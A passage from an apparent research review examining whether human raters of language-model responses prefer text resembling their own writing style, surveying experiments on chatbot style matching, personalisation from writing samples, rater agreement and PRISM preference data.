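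Earlier experiments on matching personalities also had mixed results. Rahman and Desai cite studies in which users were more engaged by a chatbot that was as extroverted as they were. They also cite one study in which matching a text-based health assistant to its users had no significant benefit, and another in which people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented their own.

### A chatbot that adjusted its style at every turn

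*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that varied a chatbot's language style directly. In it, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes about everyday topics with a companion chatbot called Kagami. For half of them, Kagami kept one style, following an instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, a program counted the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply, turned the counts into a plain-English instruction, such as to be casual, friendly and social, and added it to Kagami's prompt. Participants did not know which version they had. The experiment also varied whether Kagami had a picture, and whether the user had designed it, but this did not significantly change the effect of style.

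Brandt and Wang had predicted that people would prefer the adaptive version, but those who used it were less satisfied, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also found it less personalised and less humanlike. Trust, rapport, engagement and social presence did not differ significantly. Testing seven outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, and none of the three significant differences would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. The evidence that matching does harm is weaker than the paper's title implies, but the prediction that it helps clearly failed.

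Users of the adaptive version also gave lower ratings for whether the chatbot's language seemed to adjust to theirs, averaging 3.74 out of 5 compared with 4.14 for users of the fixed version, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. As in the study by Numaya and colleagues, people's impression of the match went along with how much they liked the chatbot and did not reflect how the researchers had set it up.

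However, the experiment is weak evidence on whether people like a chatbot that writes as they do, because the two versions resembled their users about equally. Average LSM, the function-word score, did not differ significantly between them. The fixed version's score drifted downward over the conversation while the adaptive version's held steadier, but the gap grew by only about 0.006 per turn, or 0.06 over ten turns on a scale from 0 to 1.

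The fixed version was probably matching its users already. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2026), Blevins and colleagues compared language models with people continuing the same kinds of conversation. They report that models converge strongly on a conversation's style, often more than people do, but that larger models and those trained to follow instructions converge less. Kagami ran on GPT-4.1-nano, which is trained to follow instructions but is small. It received the user's messages in every version, and that may have been enough to shift its function words toward the user's.

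*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined real conversations from the WildChat collection and found that users also adapt to models, less than models adapt to them but about as much as people adapt to one another. This suggests that the small or absent shifts in the ten-minute experiment by Derner and colleagues may not be typical.

Because both sides adapt, a similarity score from a finished conversation does not measure how alike the two styles were at the start. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) similarly warns that measuring only the user's side cannot separate real adaptation by the user from similarity produced by the model's mirroring.

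### Why matching can fail

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive version seemed incoherent. People expect a conversation partner to have a stable character. If a user sends a chatty message followed by two curt ones, a chatbot that matches the style of the user's recent messages will sound warm and then brisk for no reason the user can see, and may no longer seem like the same speaker.

This is plausible, but Brandt and Wang arrived at it after seeing the results and say they did not test it as a causal explanation. They asked people whether the chatbot's style had been consistent, but the paper does not report a comparison of the answers for the two versions, which would be an obvious first check.

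There are other possible reasons. The program reduced each user's style to a few adjectives, so many people who write very differently could get the same ones. Telling a model to be "casual" doesn't make it use articles and prepositions at a particular person's rate, which may be why average LSM hardly changed. The adaptive version could therefore have had the drawbacks of a changing style without matching users more closely.

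The adaptive chatbot may also have been less appealing because it was sometimes less friendly. The fixed one was always friendly, but the adaptive one could become more reserved with a reserved user. If nearly everyone likes friendliness, even reserved users would have liked it less as a result. The experiment by Derner and colleagues supports this, since users were more satisfied with a friendly chatbot that kept the same manner with everyone than with a brisk one. Users of the friendly chatbot also found the embassy more often, though people with written directions and no chatbot did best.

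People can match each other's style too closely, which communication researchers call overaccommodation. Brandt and Wang think this may also apply to chatbots. They advise designers to limit how far a chatbot's style can shift at once, and to keep it from copying typing errors and unusual slang.

### A debate partner that used the participant's own words

*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (2026), McMahon's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, made the two versions of a chatbot differ more from each other. Twenty people each had six debates with GPT-4o-mini on statements such as "Technology could never replace teachers". In each debate, participants first rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in at least 30 words. They then argued for up to five minutes with the chatbot, which always took the other side, and rated their agreement again. The chatbot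 imitated the participant's language in three of the debates and avoided that language in the other three.

McMahon instructed the chatbot to reach a language style matching (LSM) score of 0.80 when imitating the participant and 0.25 when avoiding imitation, but it averaged 0.58 and 0.52. The two versions differed more clearly on other measures. The imitating version reused the participant's words about twice as much as the avoiding version, and it scored 0.48 rather than 0.35 on a style measure based on embeddings of function words.

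The imitation made no significant difference to trust, enjoyment or how similar people thought the chatbot's communication style was to their own. It didn't make the chatbot more persuasive either. People moved an average of 5.7 points toward its position when it imitated them and 7.2 points when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20 people, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

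Two of the answers did differ. People found the imitating chatbot's arguments easier to understand (4.0 versus 3.2 on a five-point scale) and debating with it less mentally demanding. People who understood a chatbot's arguments better also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.63). These results fit the idea that a familiar style is easier to process, and they are the most direct evidence in these experiments that people might find text resembling their own writing easier to read.

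This evidence is still weak. McMahon asked roughly a dozen questions, so one or two significant answers could be due to chance. More importantly, the version that avoided the participant's style wrote like an analyst or a policy adviser, whichever was further from that style. Formal policy prose is harder for almost anyone to read, so the imitating version may have been easier to follow because it was plain. It also repeated the participant's words for the subject under debate, which makes a rebuttal easier to follow.

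McMahon suggests that imitation may have made the chatbot less persuasive. A debater who must keep using the opponent's vocabulary is less free to make new arguments, and the formal version may have sounded more expert. If raters react the same way, a response in their own style could seem clearer but less authoritative, and the two effects could cancel out in the vote.

### From a conversation to a pair of responses

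The experiments varied different things and asked people for different judgments, and neither is quite what happens when a rater votes.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What people judged | Implication for a rater comparing two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numaya and colleagues | Instructions to match or differ, which hardly changed perceived similarity | Liking for the conversation; similarity of style | Saying that a response "sounds like me" may only mean that she likes it |
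| Castiello and colleagues | The chatbot's personality, along with its tone and interests | Affiliation, including feeling similar | A warm response may win for being warm |
| Rahman and Desai | The strength of five traits | Trust, enjoyment and four other impressions | A moderate manner may win because most raters like it |
| Brandt and Wang | Style instructions at each turn, with average LSM unchanged | Satisfaction and six other impressions | Very little, since a single response has no earlier turns to clash with |
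| McMahon | Shared words and style, along with formality | Trust, change of opinion, ease of understanding | Familiar wording may be easier to follow without being more convincing |

The negative result for adaptive matching applies least to raters. If Brandt and Wang are right about incoherence, the problem is that the chatbot changes its manner between messages. The terse rater reads each kettle answer once, with no earlier messages to compare it with. Raters who talk with a model for several turns before voting, as some do in arenas, could notice such a change.

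The positive results may not carry over well to raters either, because people who talk to a chatbot to see whether they would get along with it are making a social judgment that raters don't make. If people prefer writing like their own because it makes them like the author, the preference should be weaker in raters. But it could be just as strong if they prefer such writing because it is easier to understand, since understanding matters in both tasks.

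All five studies also lack a sample of the user's writing from before the experiment. They infer the user's style from the conversation itself or use a personality questionnaire instead. In most of them, the version that matched the user may have been more appealing to anyone, whatever their style.

Pairing raters would solve this last problem. Take the terse rater and her chatty colleague, rewrite one good answer in each person's style, and have both of them choose between the two versions. If resemblance has no effect, both have the same chance *P* of choosing the terse version. The terse rater then chooses her own style with probability *P*, and the colleague chooses his with probability 1 − *P*. The average is

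$$\frac{P + (1 - P)}{2} = 50\%$$

however good or bad either style is. In the earlier example where the short answer was better by 0.4 and resemblance didn't matter, the terse rater chose her own style 60% of the time and the colleague chose his 40% of the time. Where the short answer was better by 0.5 and resemblance also counted, the figures were 71% and 48%, which average about 60%.

An average above 50% across many such pairs of people would mean that raters tend to prefer their own style, since shared tastes would cancel out. Beliefs about good writing could still explain that preference, but no one would have to decide which version was better or ask the raters whether either one sounded like them.

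## Whether people like to read the prose they would write

We can't tell from the terse rater's emails how she likes to be answered. She probably wants a two-line note to her landlord to sound like her, but when she asks a chatbot about limescale, she may be glad of a longer answer than she would ever write herself. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using the opposite case, a writer of long, discursive emails who prefers concise responses from an AI.

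People who will send a text as their own have an obvious reason to prefer their own style, because others will assume they wrote it. Raters usually don't have this reason, because they are judging text addressed to them, as readers.

### Text that people send as their own

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote two pieces without help and produced four more by editing drafts of about 150 words, which OpenAI's o4-mini had generated from details the person listed. The researchers then compared the texts using a style embedding.

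Editing moved the drafts toward the editor's unaided writing by 0.55 standard deviations. The edited drafts were also closer to the editor's own writing than to other participants' writing, so the edits did more than make the text sound more human. Some changes reflected personal taste, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable". One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", while others added clichés.

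However, the instructions asked participants to make the drafts reflect their personal style, so the edits show that people can move a text toward their own style, but not that they would choose to. The participants' ratings are better evidence of what they wanted. They rated the edited drafts 0.53 standard deviations more usable than the originals, and the more a text felt like their own style, the more usable they found it. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft for this kind of writing, 20 said they would rather write alone, and three said they would use the draft as it was.

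The edited drafts were still closer to model prose than to the editor's unaided writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. Part of that gap may come from the comparison, since the unaided pieces were for different occasions and a person's apology may not read like their wedding vows. But participants thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as the pieces they had written alone. Their judgments of how well a text captured their style had a correlation of only 0.24 with the embedding's measure. So even with wedding vows, people accepted text that felt like theirs and either didn't notice or didn't mind what remained of the model's style. This suggests that a rater in the author's position would respond mainly to a few habits she recognises as her own.

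Shang and colleagues asked 20 employees of one large organisation to judge replies that an AI agent might send in their name. They used a language model to fill in a 92-item questionnaire about how each person communicates, with items such as "I like to talk a lot", based on 90 days of that person's meeting transcripts and chat messages. The participants also filled it in themselves. They then ranked three unlabelled replies to each of ten workplace situations involving their own teams and tools.

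| What the model knew when writing the reply | Ranked first | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred profile, with examples of the person's behaviour | 42.5% | 3.33 |
| Only the situation | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| The person's own questionnaire answers | 25.0% | 2.95 |

Participants generally favoured replies that sounded like them, but the evidence is weak. The profiled replies were rated significantly higher than the generic ones (*p* = 0.045) but not ranked significantly higher. The published statistics also imply that the main test of the rankings treated all 200 as independent, although each person supplied ten. The profiled replies also differed in more than style, and one participant liked them for being "very specific about what we would actually do".

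More surprisingly, the replies based on people's own descriptions of their style did no better than generic ones, and ranked last. A study of raters should therefore collect their prose and not just ask them how they write.

Participants also varied. Ten mostly preferred the profiled replies, four the generic ones and two the ones based on their own answers, while four had no clear preference. One of those who preferred generic replies called the profiled version "the wrong personal" and compared it to a badly moulded mask, which is less comfortable than one that was never fitted to your face. If many people feel this way, the similarity formula used earlier is too simple. Prose that nearly matches a rater's style might appeal to them less than neutral prose, but the formula assumes that a text always becomes more appealing as it gets closer to that style.

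Another participant said the structured style they used at work was how they wanted to be presented and not really who they were. An author's ideal style may therefore be the one they aspire to, which would make samples of their actual writing an imperfect guide to it.

### Inferring preferences from writing samples

Some personalisation methods assume that people's writing shows what they want from a model. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes one, PROSE, which turns a few writing samples into a written list of preferences.

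Suppose the terse rater has written an email declining a meeting. PROSE asks a language model to write the same email, using whatever description of her preferences it has so far. The model compares its email with hers and revises the description to reduce the difference, perhaps by adding "use at most two sentences". It then tries again with the new description. If *x* is the task, *w* her email, *ŵ*ₛ the model's attempt in round *s* and *p*ₛ the description at that point, each round consists of

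$$\hat{w}_s = \text{write}(x,\, p_s), \qquad p_{s+1} = \text{revise}(p_s,\, w,\, \hat{w}_s)$$

The rounds stop when the two emails match, when the description no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds (five in the experiments). The model then splits the descriptions into separate preferences and checks each against her other relevant samples. It scores how strongly each sample supports the preference, from −2 to 2, and drops the preference if the average is too low. This removes quirks that appeared in only one email. For a new task, PROSE retrieves up to three relevant samples and combines the preferences it inferred from them.

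Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored the resulting texts on a scale where 0% means writing with no information about the user and 100% means writing with the user's true preferences. Across four models, PROSE averaged about 73%, and an earlier method, CIPHER, averaged 40%. Just showing the model the user's past writing scored about 84%, and combining this with PROSE scored 88%.

But GPT-4o simulated the users in these tests. It wrote the samples from lists of preferences that the researchers had given it, such as "be sharply critical", so the samples were bound to reflect those preferences. Sixteen people also compared some of the outputs and favoured the combined method over past writing alone 69.4% of the time, but those outputs also followed the invented preferences rather than the participants' own. The results show that PROSE can recover a style from writing samples, but not that people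 want to read text in the style they write.

The assumption is reasonable if the task is to draft the terse rater's emails. But Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also suggest using the inferred preferences to generate personalised preference pairs for training. If a developer did this for ordinary questions, the training data would favour responses in each user's own style, whether or not the user preferred them. For example, the terse rater would get clipped explanations of limescale because she writes clipped emails.

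### Text that people only read

People don't always seem to want to read the kind of prose they write. Most of Oppenheimer's undergraduates admitted to padding their vocabulary, but undergraduate readers rated padded text lower. The chatbots in the previous section that matched their users were also mostly addressing them as readers, which may partly explain why matching had so little effect.

Raters are human, so if they like prose that resembles their own, they might be expected to like responses that sound human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested whether people do. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text *s* is as the words of a person and as the words of a thing:

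$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{“He said } s\text{”}) + P(\text{“She said } s\text{”})}{P(\text{“It said } s\text{”})}$$

"Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below zero. High-scoring texts tend to contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language.

In all five preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, the preferred responses were less human-like on average, by 1% to 4%. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the average score was 0.04 for preferred responses and 0.08 for the others. Greetings were the only PRISM topic where people seemed to favour more human-like responses, but that difference was not significant.

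These differences are small, and not all the datasets record people's judgments of model responses. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback, and Reddit users voted on other people's comments in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The responses also differed in much more than tone. In a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human and had people compare its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like response in 40% of the comparisons and the original in 36%, which is not a significant difference. Some people found the less human-like responses more concise, or disliked a machine apologizing. Others preferred the original because it was friendlier.

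By the same measure, people write more human-like answers to the same prompts than models do. So on this one dimension, readers seem to slightly prefer writing that differs from how people typically write. This is a shared taste, so it can't show whether individual raters favour their own style. Raters might favour their own style and still prefer less human-like responses overall because those responses contain more information.

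A better test would check whether raters whose own prose scores high on HumT are more tolerant of responses that score high. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, age, race or familiarity with language models, but none of these is a good substitute for a sample of someone's prose. PRISM might provide such samples, because its participants wrote short survey answers before their conversations. HumT uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so these answers could be long enough to score. The model responses may still have echoed each person's prompt, which would complicate the result.

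In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 100 university students compare 134 pairs of answers, each with one answer by a model and one posted by a user on Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. The students chose which answer looked more like a real user's and, separately, which they would "prefer to like or endorse". By majority vote, they judged the model's answer less human in 93.3% of the pairs but preferred it in 60.4%.

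Zhang and colleagues also report that the majority's two choices differed in 56.7% of pairs. These three percentages determine how often each combination occurred.

| | Preferred the model's answer | Preferred the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answer looked more human | 74 pairs | 51 pairs |
| The model's answer looked more human | 7 pairs | 2 pairs |

When students thought the person's answer looked more human, they still preferred the model's 59% of the time. But looking human doesn't seem to have hurt the model's answers, since students preferred seven of the nine that looked more human than the person's. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model's answers after removing excessive explanation. These looked more human than the person's answer in 31.1% of pairs and received 67.4% of the preference votes. The original answers received 60.4%, but the difference could be due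 to chance.

The online answers came from a dataset that included both popular and unpopular posts, so some were probably careless. The students may have chosen the model's answers because they were better rather than because they sounded like a machine. Both questions appeared on the same page, so answering one could have influenced the answer to the other. The experiment shows that people can prefer an answer that sounds less like a person, but it can't show whether they prefer answers that sound like themselves, because nobody collected the students' own writing.

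### A style chosen to suit the reader

The style that suits a reader might depend on who she is but differ from the style she writes in. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) explored this with simulated users and a set of assistant styles, such as a knowledgeable friend or a compact expert. A language model picked a style to suit each user, based partly on how the user typed. In 604 conversations, replies in the matched style beat replies in a random style by 60.0% to 39.9%. But they only tied, 49.7% to 50.1%, with replies from a model that had a description of the user but no instruction to use a particular style.

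No people took part in this comparison, which used synthetic users and a language model, MiniMax-M2.5, as the judge. According to the paper, the same model also picked the matching styles, so the 60% may only mean that its judgments matched its own choices. It also picked some styles far more often than others. In the conversations that Doan and colleagues later released, the two most common of the 12 styles account for 43%, compared with the 17% expected from random choice. If the judge rated those two styles higher in general, the matched replies would win even if they didn't suit the individual users.

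The tie suggests that a description of the user was already enough to shape the reply. Such descriptions also make replies much shorter, cutting the typical length from 521 words to 266 in a larger trial. Doan and colleagues then trained two models on replies written with these descriptions. The judge preferred these models' responses to those of models trained on ordinary replies, but after a correction for length, that preference mostly disappeared or reversed. The judge may have preferred the responses largely because they were shorter, rather than because they suited the user better.

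### Which position a rater is in

Whether a rater judges a response as text to send or text to read depends partly on the prompt. People who ask for emails, essays, job applications or social media posts will send the text as their own, while people who ask for explanations, advice or technical help will read it themselves. The terse rater should therefore favour her own style most clearly when judging drafts. The evidence doesn't support a firm prediction for the kettle question, and she might even prefer the longer answer.

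However, a rater often compares two drafts of an apology that a stranger asked for. She may imagine sending the apology, receiving it or marking it as a teacher would, and only imagining sending it gives her a reason to want it to sound like her. OpenAI asked its contractors which output they would rather receive, which encouraged them to judge as readers. An arena visitor who asks for an email he intends to send judges it much more like its author, so own-style preference should be strongest in votes like his.

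Combining all kinds of prompts in one analysis could hide this difference. Suppose a fifth of the prompts ask for drafts, and resemblance to the terse rater's own writing gives the shorter version a lead of 0.4 on those prompts but has no effect on the others. If the two versions are equally good, she chooses the shorter one 60% of the time for drafts and 50% for other prompts, which averages 52%. A researcher who saw only the average would report a slight preference across all tasks, when the rater has a substantial one for drafts and none for other tasks.

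Researchers could test the distinction by changing the rater's role and keeping the text the same. They could ask some raters which answer they would send to a colleague who wants to know why the kettle needs descaling, and ask others which answer they would like to receive if they had asked the question themselves. If the desire to sound like oneself matters, raters who write tersely should pick the short answer more often as senders than as askers, and those who write long, friendly emails should pick the long one more often as senders. If each group favours its own style equally in both roles, ease of reading or beliefs about good writing would be a better explanation.

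## How far raters differ from one another

If raters favour responses that resemble their own writing, a terse rater and a chatty one should disagree more often than two terse raters would. We can detect this preference from votes only through such differences, so the total disagreement between raters limits how strong the preference can be. But raters also disagree because they hold different opinions, apply different standards or stop paying attention.

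### What one rating is worth

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured agreement on 100 pairs of responses taken from PRISM. Of their 94 participants, 48 read the responses and the rest heard them read aloud. Each person scored both responses in up to 20 pairs on a slider like PRISM's, so about nine readers scored each response. The statistical model behind the analysis splits the score that rater *i* gives response *j* into four parts:

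$$r_{ij} = \mu + a_j + c_i + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a*ⱼ is how far raters in general place this response above or below it, *c*ᵢ is how generous this rater is with every response, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in individual scores that comes from the response:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

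For text, the reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.241 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30), so roughly three-quarters of the variation in scores came from differences between raters or from chance. Averaging several people's scores cancels out much of this variation. By the formula used earlier for the average of three outsiders' ratings, reliability rises to about 0.49 with three raters and 0.74 with nine.

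A preference for one's own style would be part of *e*, not *c*, because a rater who gives every response ten extra points still votes the same way. Generosity doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. When Broukhim and colleagues compared only which response in each pair readers preferred, agreement was still just 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha.

So the ICC of 0.241 is compatible with a large own-style preference but isn't evidence of one, since the same figure could arise if nobody cared about style and everyone rated carelessly. The quarter of the variance that raters share doesn't reflect only quality, because it also includes any tastes that most raters have in common.

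Raters have the most room to differ when two responses are about equally good. Broukhim and colleagues also had language models score the responses. A single rater picked the same winner as the full panel 76% to 78% of the time on prompts where the models' scores were furthest apart, but only 49% to 52% of the time where the scores were closest. The two kettle answers are close in quality, so one person's vote on them would be almost no help in predicting what other people prefer.

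### Raters who disagree with themselves

A terse rater's writing style hardly changes from week to week, so a preference for responses that resemble it should push her votes the same way each time. If two raters disagree about a pair of responses, and the disagreement disappears or reverses when one of them judges the same pair again, it must have another cause.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons between two responses, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Suppose, ignoring ties, that each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability *p* on each occasion. Then

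$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

and *p* is 0.8. Two people with identical tastes and the same unsteadiness would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues cite two earlier text studies, in which different people agreed 63% of the time and 73% to 77% of the time. The tasks were not the same, but the similarity of the figures suggests that much of the disagreement between raters could be plain inconsistency. Slight preferences were also less stable than strong ones, so the researchers left them out when they tested models. An own-style preference would probably show up mostly as slight preferences.

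In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, described earlier, raters judged the same material twice, once by scoring each response separately and once by choosing between two responses. Raters agreed with themselves barely more often than with each other. When the separate scores are turned into choices, they match the same rater's direct choices 60% of the time (a kappa of 0.50), while two different raters choosing directly agreed 59% of the time (0.40). The change of format adds some disagreement of its own, so this comparison understates how consistent people are.

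The pattern of disagreement is more informative. The same two people judged each pair of responses in both formats, so the responses and the raters' own prose stayed the same. If own style strongly affected their judgments, they should have disagreed over the same pairs both times. But the size of their disagreement over a pair in one format correlated at only about 0.2 with its size in the other. Random error lowers such a correlation, so these raters could still have had a modest preference for their own style, but it can't have been the main reason they disagreed.

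Some inconsistencies are large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to identical content. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers attributed only one of the 44 cases to a real change of preference. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is. Inconsistency within individuals also seems to go with disagreement between them. When participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated moral choices, they agreed with one another much less on the scenarios where individuals were less consistent.

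### Lasting differences in taste

Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 scores from 1,396 PRISM participants and estimated how much each of 12 features raised or lowered a response's score compared with other responses to the same prompt. They then separated differences that persisted across a person's conversations from differences between one conversation and the next. The lasting differences were clear for five features. The figures below are in points on the 100-point scale, for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature.

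| Feature of the response | Average effect on the score | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 4.39 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | 3.43 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 1.97 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repetitive text) | +1.58 | 2.72 |
| Density of numbers and names | −0.51 | 2.42 |

People differed most over length, which is also where the terse rater and her colleague differ most. If tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in ten prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

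These figures set a rough upper limit on how much raters' own style could affect their preference for length. Even if the length of people's own prose completely explained their taste for length, someone who writes one standard deviation more tersely than average would still give a longer answer about 1.2 extra points, and someone one standard deviation more expansive than average would give it about 10. A typical terse writer would therefore be nearly indifferent to length rather than favour the short answer. However, PRISM's responses were short, and a terse rater might react differently to a page-long answer.

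Lasting differences in raters' taste for length account for about 3% of the variance in scores among responses to the same prompt, as calculated from the published estimates. The total for all 12 features is about 8%, which counts any overlap between them twice and is still far below the three-quarters that the ICC leaves unexplained. A preference for one's own style could explain at most that 8% if it worked through these features, but it could explain additional variance if it worked through sentence rhythm or word choice.

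Chen and colleagues also tested something close to the own-style hypothesis, using PRISM's two survey texts, in which participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI. They first built a model to predict which of two responses a person would score higher, based on features of the responses and their similarity to a pool of other participants' texts. It was right for 65.8% of pairs. They then added each response's similarity to the participant's own text. The resulting change in accuracy measures what resemblance to the participant's writing adds to resemblance to other people's. Accuracy changed by −0.03 percentage points (95% interval −0.11 to 0.05) with the self-descriptions and by 0.06 points (−0.01 to 0.13) with the wishes about AI.

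This is the closest to a direct test of whether raters give higher scores to responses that resemble their own writing, and it found almost no relationship. But the similarity measure was a sentence embedding that mainly captures meaning. A participant who wrote about her faith would count as similar to a response that mentioned faith, even if she wrote in fragments and the response was a sermon. The result therefore suggests that people don't much favour responses that share the subject matter of their self-descriptions, but it provides little evidence about style. Repeating the analysis with a style embedding would be an easy improvement, though the texts would still be short.

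Chen and colleagues found that participants rewarded length more when they had written a longer prompt, by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. A preference for one's own style would produce this pattern, but so would a need for detailed answers to detailed questions. When the researchers accounted for prompt length and the type of conversation, the differences between people in their lasting taste for length shrank by less than 4%, so a habit of writing long prompts explains little of those differences. Prompts are a poor sample of someone's prose, though, since many people write more tersely to a chatbot than to a friend.

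PRISM also allows a comparison between people who wrote a prompt and strangers. Models tend to copy a prompt's style, so if people like their own style, the prompt's writer should score the responses higher than a stranger would. Broukhim and colleagues compared their readers' scores with the prompt writers' original scores, which were 0.41 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups came from different countries and rated the responses years apart, and one group may have been more generous in general. Still, prompt writers have several reasons to like responses to their own prompts, and they did not score them visibly higher.

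Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. How participants ranked the importance of broad qualities, such as being factual or creative, did not predict the weight they gave to length. To check whether terse writers want terse answers, researchers would do better to ask people about length than about "helpfulness".

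However, it is hard to tell how a particular person's tastes differ from other people's. The most useful personal information that Chen and colleagues tried improved their predictions by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model with no personal information improved them by 1.11. This is consistent with the small benefit that Kirk and colleagues found from training on individuals' own ratings. With a median of six conversations per person, estimates of someone's tastes from one half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half. Simulations showed that this would happen even if people had lasting differences of the estimated size. An own-style study has an advantage because it can measure a rater's style from her prose instead of inferring her tastes from a few scores.

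### Personality, age and gender

Personality could link how people write to what they like if it shapes both. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in two steps in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*. First, they selected roughly 1,100 to 1,500 pairs of responses with similar meaning from each of three public preference datasets. A program scored every response on nine style features, such as richness of information and friendliness, and a regression estimated how each feature changed the odds that a response was preferred.

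Richness raised the odds by 88.6% in one dataset and 68.3% in another, but had no significant effect in the third. Friendliness mattered only in the first and figurative language only in the second. Chevi and colleagues take this as a sign that different populations have different tastes. But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, and none records who the raters were, so these regressions can't show whether any rater preferred her own style.

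Ten British residents in their twenties who used language models daily then took part in an experiment. They completed a short personality questionnaire and adjusted sliders, such as one for friendliness, until they got the response they liked best. After filtering, 162 judgments remained. More extroverted participants preferred responses that were less friendly and contained less information, and more agreeable participants preferred a more authoritative tone.

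The result for extroverts is hard to reconcile with similarity-attraction, and with experiments in which extroverts felt closer to an extroverted chatbot or preferred an extroverted voice. But ten people are far too few to settle this, since one unusually reserved extrovert could reverse the result. Chevi and colleagues also tested five personality traits and trust in language models against nine features each. Those 54 tests should produce about three false positives at the usual significance threshold even if personality had no effect. They call the study preliminary and advise caution.

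Kyrychenko and colleagues used a larger sample, 1,394 PRISM participants, to test whether age, gender and ethnicity changed which qualities people rewarded in responses. People under 45 gave lower scores than older people to responses that were toxic or told a personal story. But preferences for compassion, respect and a sense of shared interests were much the same across the groups. Participants who wanted AI to reflect their own values gave less credit for reasoning and nuance, and more for curiosity. Chen and colleagues found that the same people also rewarded length less, which may be the same effect, since careful reasoning makes responses longer.

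Demographic information does little to predict individual ratings. Adding it, along with experience of AI, to Chen and colleagues' model made the predictions worse by 0.55 points. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged things like how polite an email was or how offensive a comment was. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating, giving some versions of the model the rater's age, gender, race and education, others a number identifying the rater, and others only the text.

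For new texts rated by people in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions a little, and the rater's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For people who weren't in the training data, adding demographics gave no meaningful advantage over using the text alone. The earlier gain from demographics had come mainly from raters whose unusual combination of attributes in effect identified them.

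So raters have lasting habits of judgment that a demographic profile doesn't capture. One could be a preference for their own style. Another could be harsh marking, which the identifying number would also reveal but which doesn't affect a choice between two responses. A variation on the experiment could distinguish these by training the model to predict choices between pairs, replacing the number with a sample of the rater's prose, and testing it on new people. If the prose improved the predictions, it would have to contain information about people's tastes beyond what their age and gender provide.

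*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined how characteristics of the rater combine with features of the text. In a dataset of offensive comments and another of hate speech, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself after the analysis allowed for differences between individuals. An earlier study of the offensive comments had reported such effects without making that allowance. A few combinations did have an effect; for example, the older the raters were, the more their scores depended on how many hateful words a comment contained. A preference for one's own style would likewise make a feature of the text affect some raters' scores more than others', so a study that compared only raters' average scores would miss it.

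### OpenAI's two groups of contractors

The team of contractors who ranked outputs for OpenAI in 2022 had also written the demonstrations used to train the models. If they liked their own team's style, they should have preferred the trained models more strongly than outsiders did. Ouyang and colleagues had a separate group of contractors compare the models. This group came from the same suppliers but had written no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred the trained models to GPT-3 about as strongly as the original contractors did.

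The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the votes of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose votes they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by contractors in the remaining group. The gap of 2.8 percentage points suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences that other contractors shared.

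Both results are weak tests of whether raters prefer responses that resemble their own writing. The reward models had no information about who cast each vote, so they could not have learned that one contractor liked short answers and another liked long ones. The two teams may also have written alike, since they came from the same suppliers. The results are still evidence against a strong preference for one particular team's house style.

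### Lessons from essay marking

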